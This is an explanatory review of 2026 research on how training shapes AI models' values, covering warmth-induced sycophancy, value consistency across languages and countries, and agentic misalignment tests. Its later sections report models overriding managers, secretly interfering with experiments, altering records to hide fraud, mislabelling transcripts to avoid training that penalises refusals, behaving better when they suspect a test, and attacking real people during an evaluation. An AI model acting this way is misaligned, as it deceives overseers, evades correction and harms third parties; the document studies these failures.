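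How a model arranges values internally matters for how developers write a specification. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then placed a response that violated the values in the conversation and tested whether the model still kept to them. Models were more robust when the values in their set had similar internal directions (correlation 0.43). Similarity between the values' definitions did not significantly predict robustness (0.12). Values whose definitions fit well together may therefore be less stable in training than they appear.

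Training can also have broad effects that are useful, the reverse of emergent misalignment. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained an OpenAI model on realistic conversations, rewarding traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. These conversations were a small part of its training, and the researchers used no documents about the traits. On 44 of 53 evaluations, the model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. Training only on conversations about health also reduced deception and cheating on tasks unrelated to health. Because the health conversations could already exercise several of the traits, this is stronger evidence that a trait learned in one subject transfers to others than that learning one value improves other values.

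### Side effects of warmth and other virtues

Training on a good trait can also make a model worse in other respects. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten responses.

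The warm models gave more wrong answers to questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, and it reached 11.9 points when users said they were sad. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. Sycophancy means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, while a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

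The warmth itself seems to have caused the extra errors. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these made about as many errors as the original models or fewer. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

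The examples contained no instruction to be less accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so warm text also tends to avoid contradicting people. The models may have learned a familiar kind of warmth that includes agreeing with people. The models date from 2024, and more elaborate training may avoid the effect.

A wider study suggests that other traits besides warmth have such effects. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 15 values, using existing pairs of responses in which only one expressed the value, and also instructed the trained models to express it. With every value, including privacy and legality, the models became more validating and more likely to express empathy. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed.

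Training on one value also had less obvious effects on others. Models trained on honesty, empathy or legality refused more harmful requests, while those trained on creativity refused fewer and became less safe than models trained on deception or violence. Training on justice also led to more expressions of fairness, and training on creativity to more talk of innovation. The values in each of these pairs are close in meaning, so the findings seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result. But Arora and colleagues had another model label the values expressed in a text, and it could easily give one sentence both labels, whereas Liu and colleagues measured which action a model favoured when values conflicted.

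The increase in validation may not come from each value separately. Empathy was the most common of the 15 values in the training data, and a response chosen because it protects privacy may also be sympathetic. The instruction to express the value could have contributed too. Without a comparison model trained on similar pairs chosen at random, it's hard to tell how much of the change comes from the intended value and how much from the usual style of these datasets.

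If models learn warmth and agreement together because the examples rarely separate them, adding more examples of the same kind won't teach models to separate the two. Ibrahim and colleagues propose adding examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's responses. Those examples would fit "be kind" but not "agree with the user". It is not yet known whether training on them would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

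## Values of released models across languages and situations

In the training experiments, researchers knew which data had changed the model. The training data of a released model is mostly secret, so researchers can't tell from its behaviour what a particular example taught it. They can still observe whether its values stay the same when the language, the user or the task changes.

### Claude in twenty languages

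Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample includes about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) and language (the 20 most common on Claude.ai).

The researchers started with 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's responses, and merged similar ones into 339. Claude then labelled each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. A statistical procedure used these labels to find values that tend to appear together, and arranged them along four axes:

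| One end | Other end |
|---|---|
| Deference to what the user wants | Caution about risk and harm |
| Warmth and encouragement | Rigor and accuracy |
| Depth of explanation | Brevity |
| Candor about uncertainty | Execution, meaning a polished and confident answer |

Claude's responses varied most across languages in warmth and rigor. Claude leaned furthest toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed people's ideas. It leaned furthest toward rigor in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Deference and caution varied less, though Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

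People who write in Hindi may ask for different things from people who write in Russian, so the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed. But Claude also produced the labels used for these controls. If Claude treats an ordinary courtesy in Hindi as a sign of warmth, some of the difference between languages comes from the labelling.

The four axes capture only 15 percent of the variation in the labels, so most of the differences in values between conversations lie outside them. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small relative to the variation across conversations. One of the largest was Opus 4.7's lean toward caution, at 0.24 standard deviations. If conversations follow a normal curve, about 59 percent of Opus 4.7's would fall on the cautious side of the overall average, instead of 50 percent. The language results are also averages,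 so they are a poor guide to any single conversation.

Anthropic has not established what causes the differences between languages. Training for consistent values may work better in languages with more data, or the text in some languages may contain more professional writing. The differences don't imply that Claude has a separate concept of honesty for each language. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Value in Large Language Models* (2024) found value concepts that held across 16 languages in three families of older models. A model can also share a concept across languages, as with the features for "small", but express it differently in each.

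### Translated questions

Real conversations rarely contain the same request in two languages. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a 2026 forum post, describes a small experiment with translated prompts. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini) and two Claude models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) rated social topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society". The experiment covered four languages, with 20 samples for each rating.

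Prompts in Arabic generally lowered the ratings for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and raised those for Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Ratings for gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable. Sonnet 4.6 rated almost everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused to answer all 20 times. The two larger models' ratings varied more between languages, but the difference was not statistically significant.

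Translation may change the meaning of a question, a limitation noted in the post. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, reduced this problem by using survey questions that people had translated into eight European languages. They gave multiple-choice questions about values to more than thirty models and varied details such as answer order to check whether a model's choice was stable.

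Labat and colleagues tested whether language models answer questions about values the same way in every language, like a polyglot, or differently in each, like a multitude of monolingual models. They found some of both. Larger models fine-tuned to follow instructions were more consistent overall, and on some questions every model agreed in every language. But all the consistent, fine-tuned models also gave language-specific answers to certain questions. Inconsistency across languages is therefore not just random noise from weak models, and an average consistency score would not show which values it affects.

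### Users from different countries

Users who write in the same language can also come from different cultures. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) turned 55 questions from the World Values Survey into requests for advice. For example, a question about whether homosexuality is justifiable became a request from a parent whose son had just come out. Claude Sonnet 4 answered each request once with no country named and once for each of 12 countries, named in an opening sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Another copy of Claude then rated the advice on the original survey scale. A human coder who checked 40 of these ratings mostly agreed with them.

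The stated country had almost no effect on the substance of the advice. The average shift was 0.108 standard deviations, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect, and no country's overall shift was statistically significant. Where survey data existed for the country, the position changed in only 25 percent of comparisons, and 60 percent of those changes moved toward the country's average.

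Pourdavood concludes that Claude adapted its framing, but not its position, to the user's culture. The evidence that the framing adapted is weaker, because the mix of blunt, balanced and deferential answers was largely the same for every country and varied much more by subject. Claude gave direct advice in 80 percent of answers about gender and family but only 13 percent of answers about contested moral questions such as abortion.

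In the study, Claude also answered the survey questions directly. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, its answers fell outside the range of the 90 national averages, which Pourdavood describes as positions that no human population holds. The comparison exaggerates how unusual Claude's answers are, because a national average can reach the end of a scale only if everyone chooses that end. Claude rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, and the highest national average was 9.02, so many people in that country must also have answered 10.

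The two experiments used different models and measures, so they don't establish that a model's values change with language but not with culture. A rating between 0 and 100 can also show a shift too small to change the advice. A better comparison would vary both language and culture at once, for example by asking the same question in Arabic from Stockholm and in English from Cairo.

### One value applied to different norms

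An abstract value should lead to different verdicts when the relevant facts differ. In Sweden, anyone may pick wild berries on private land, so a model with a general concept of theft should not condemn it there. The model should judge it differently in a country where the berries belong to the landowner, because the same value then applies to different facts about ownership and consent. But if its verdict on the Swedish case changed when the question was asked in Hindi instead of English, the verdict would depend on something irrelevant to theft.

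Differences in politeness are harder to classify. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Suppose the plan's sales forecast is unrealistic, and Claude says so bluntly in Russian but more gently in Hindi, after some praise. Claude has applied the same standard of honesty under different conversational norms if both readers learn that the forecast is unrealistic, but the standard has changed if the Hindi reader doesn't. The four axes can't distinguish these cases because they measure which values a response expresses, not what the reader learns. The earlier finding that training for warmth made models less accurate is a reason to check whether gentler responses still convey the problem.

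The ratings of social topics are similarly ambiguous. A model might interpret an Arabic question about what is good "for society" as a question about Arabic-speaking societies, and report the attitudes common there. That would explain the lower ratings for homosexuality, but it fits less well with the stable ratings for gender equality, on which countries also disagree widely. A follow-up experiment could name the society in the prompt. If the gap between languages remained, it would be clearer evidence that the model's value depends on the language.

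A model can also be consistent without having the intended value. A universalist would want Sonnet 4's consistent advice, because it gives everyone the same support for equality and autonomy. A pluralist might object that advice about a family conflict should depend on the consequences for the user who follows it, which vary with where they live. Anthropic's constitution doesn't specify how the values Claude expresses should vary between languages, so there is no agreed standard for how much variation is too much.

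### Agents in new situations

Released models also work as agents with access to files, messages and other tools. After the training that Kutasov and colleagues describe, Claude models did much better on the original blackmail tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in other simulated workplaces, using models from six developers, and found four new kinds.

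In one scenario, a research agent objected to an experiment on another AI, and its managers overruled it. In another, the founder of a failed company wanted help hiding from investors a payment to himself. The table shows how often some of the models misbehaved in 20 runs of each scenario.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment without permission | Altered records that could expose the fraud |
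|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 (11 secretly) | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 (none secretly) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 (none secretly) | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 (none secretly) | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 (none secretly) | 19 |

The two failures don't seem to come from one bad disposition. Grok rarely overrode its managers but nearly always helped the founder, while Sonnet often overrode its managers and never altered the records. Following instructions too readily would explain Grok's results, and acting too readily on its own judgement would explain Sonnet's. Within the fraud scenario alone, GPT-5.5 helped the founder in some runs, recognised the fraud and refused in others, and warned the victims without permission in still others. It must be able to recognise this kind of fraud, so its failures are poor evidence that it lacks the concept.

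Lynch and colleagues caution that 20 runs are too few to rank models. They also deliberately looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates don't indicate how often such failures happen in real use.

In their most controlled experiment, a model read transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether that AI had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the model was told that transcripts with that label would be used to train future models not to refuse in this way, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86 percent of the time. When it was told instead that "compliant" transcripts would serve as the bad examples, the figure fell to 17 percent. For Opus 4.8, it fell from 74 to 3 percent.

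Only the stated consequence had changed, so concern about it must have influenced the labels. An explicit option to decline helped, but Claude models still gave the wrong label in 4 to 27 percent of cases where the correct one would have penalised refusals. Four models from other developers gave the wrong label only 1 to 14 percent of the time in the original version, but the transcripts involved AI welfare and surveillance, which Claude models may be especially inclined to treat as morally important.

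A habit of refusing certain requests would not explain this result, because labelling a transcript looks nothing like refusing a request. Claude seems to have a fairly general concern for protecting ethical refusals, and in this task that concern took priority over accuracy. In the fourth scenario, Opus 4.5 similarly acted on a legitimate concern about a misleading safety claim. After its managers told it to drop the matter, it gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a message to outsiders.

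The new failures show that Claude's earlier training did not reach every situation. In some of them, a value that already applied widely overrode another one, which suggests that spreading good values more widely would not be enough.

### Models that suspect a test

All these scenarios were simulations, and a model may behave differently if it recognises one. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found when it tested models before release. In one of these tests, according to 凤凰网科技, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise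 evaluations.

A calculation shows how much this could matter. The rate of bad behaviour that a test measures is

measured rate = 0.96 × (rate when the model considers a test) + 0.04 × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it considers that it may be in a test, and misbehaves 5 percent of the time otherwise. In 1,000 runs, there would be only 40 where it didn't consider this, and it would misbehave in about two of them. The measured rate would be 0.2 percent, 25 times lower than the rate in those 40 runs. This is the worst case, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it, and a model with good values would behave well either way.

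The effect of suspicion on behaviour has to be measured separately. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, and its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent. This suggests that test awareness accounted for some of the model's good behaviour. Anthropic's internal readings of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

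*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, but by Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 may have learned to avoid cheating when someone is measuring its behaviour, which is a different value from honesty. It might also have inferred from the line that cheating was unwanted, and a model with honest intentions could use that information too.

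Test awareness doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured moved success rates in opposite directions depending on whether the description was right or wrong. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore fail it for reasons that don't apply in real use.

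Bad behaviour still matters when the model thought nothing was real. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. In them, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. Mythos 5 could evidently identify the harm when asked, but this often did not stop it from attacking when it had another task to complete.
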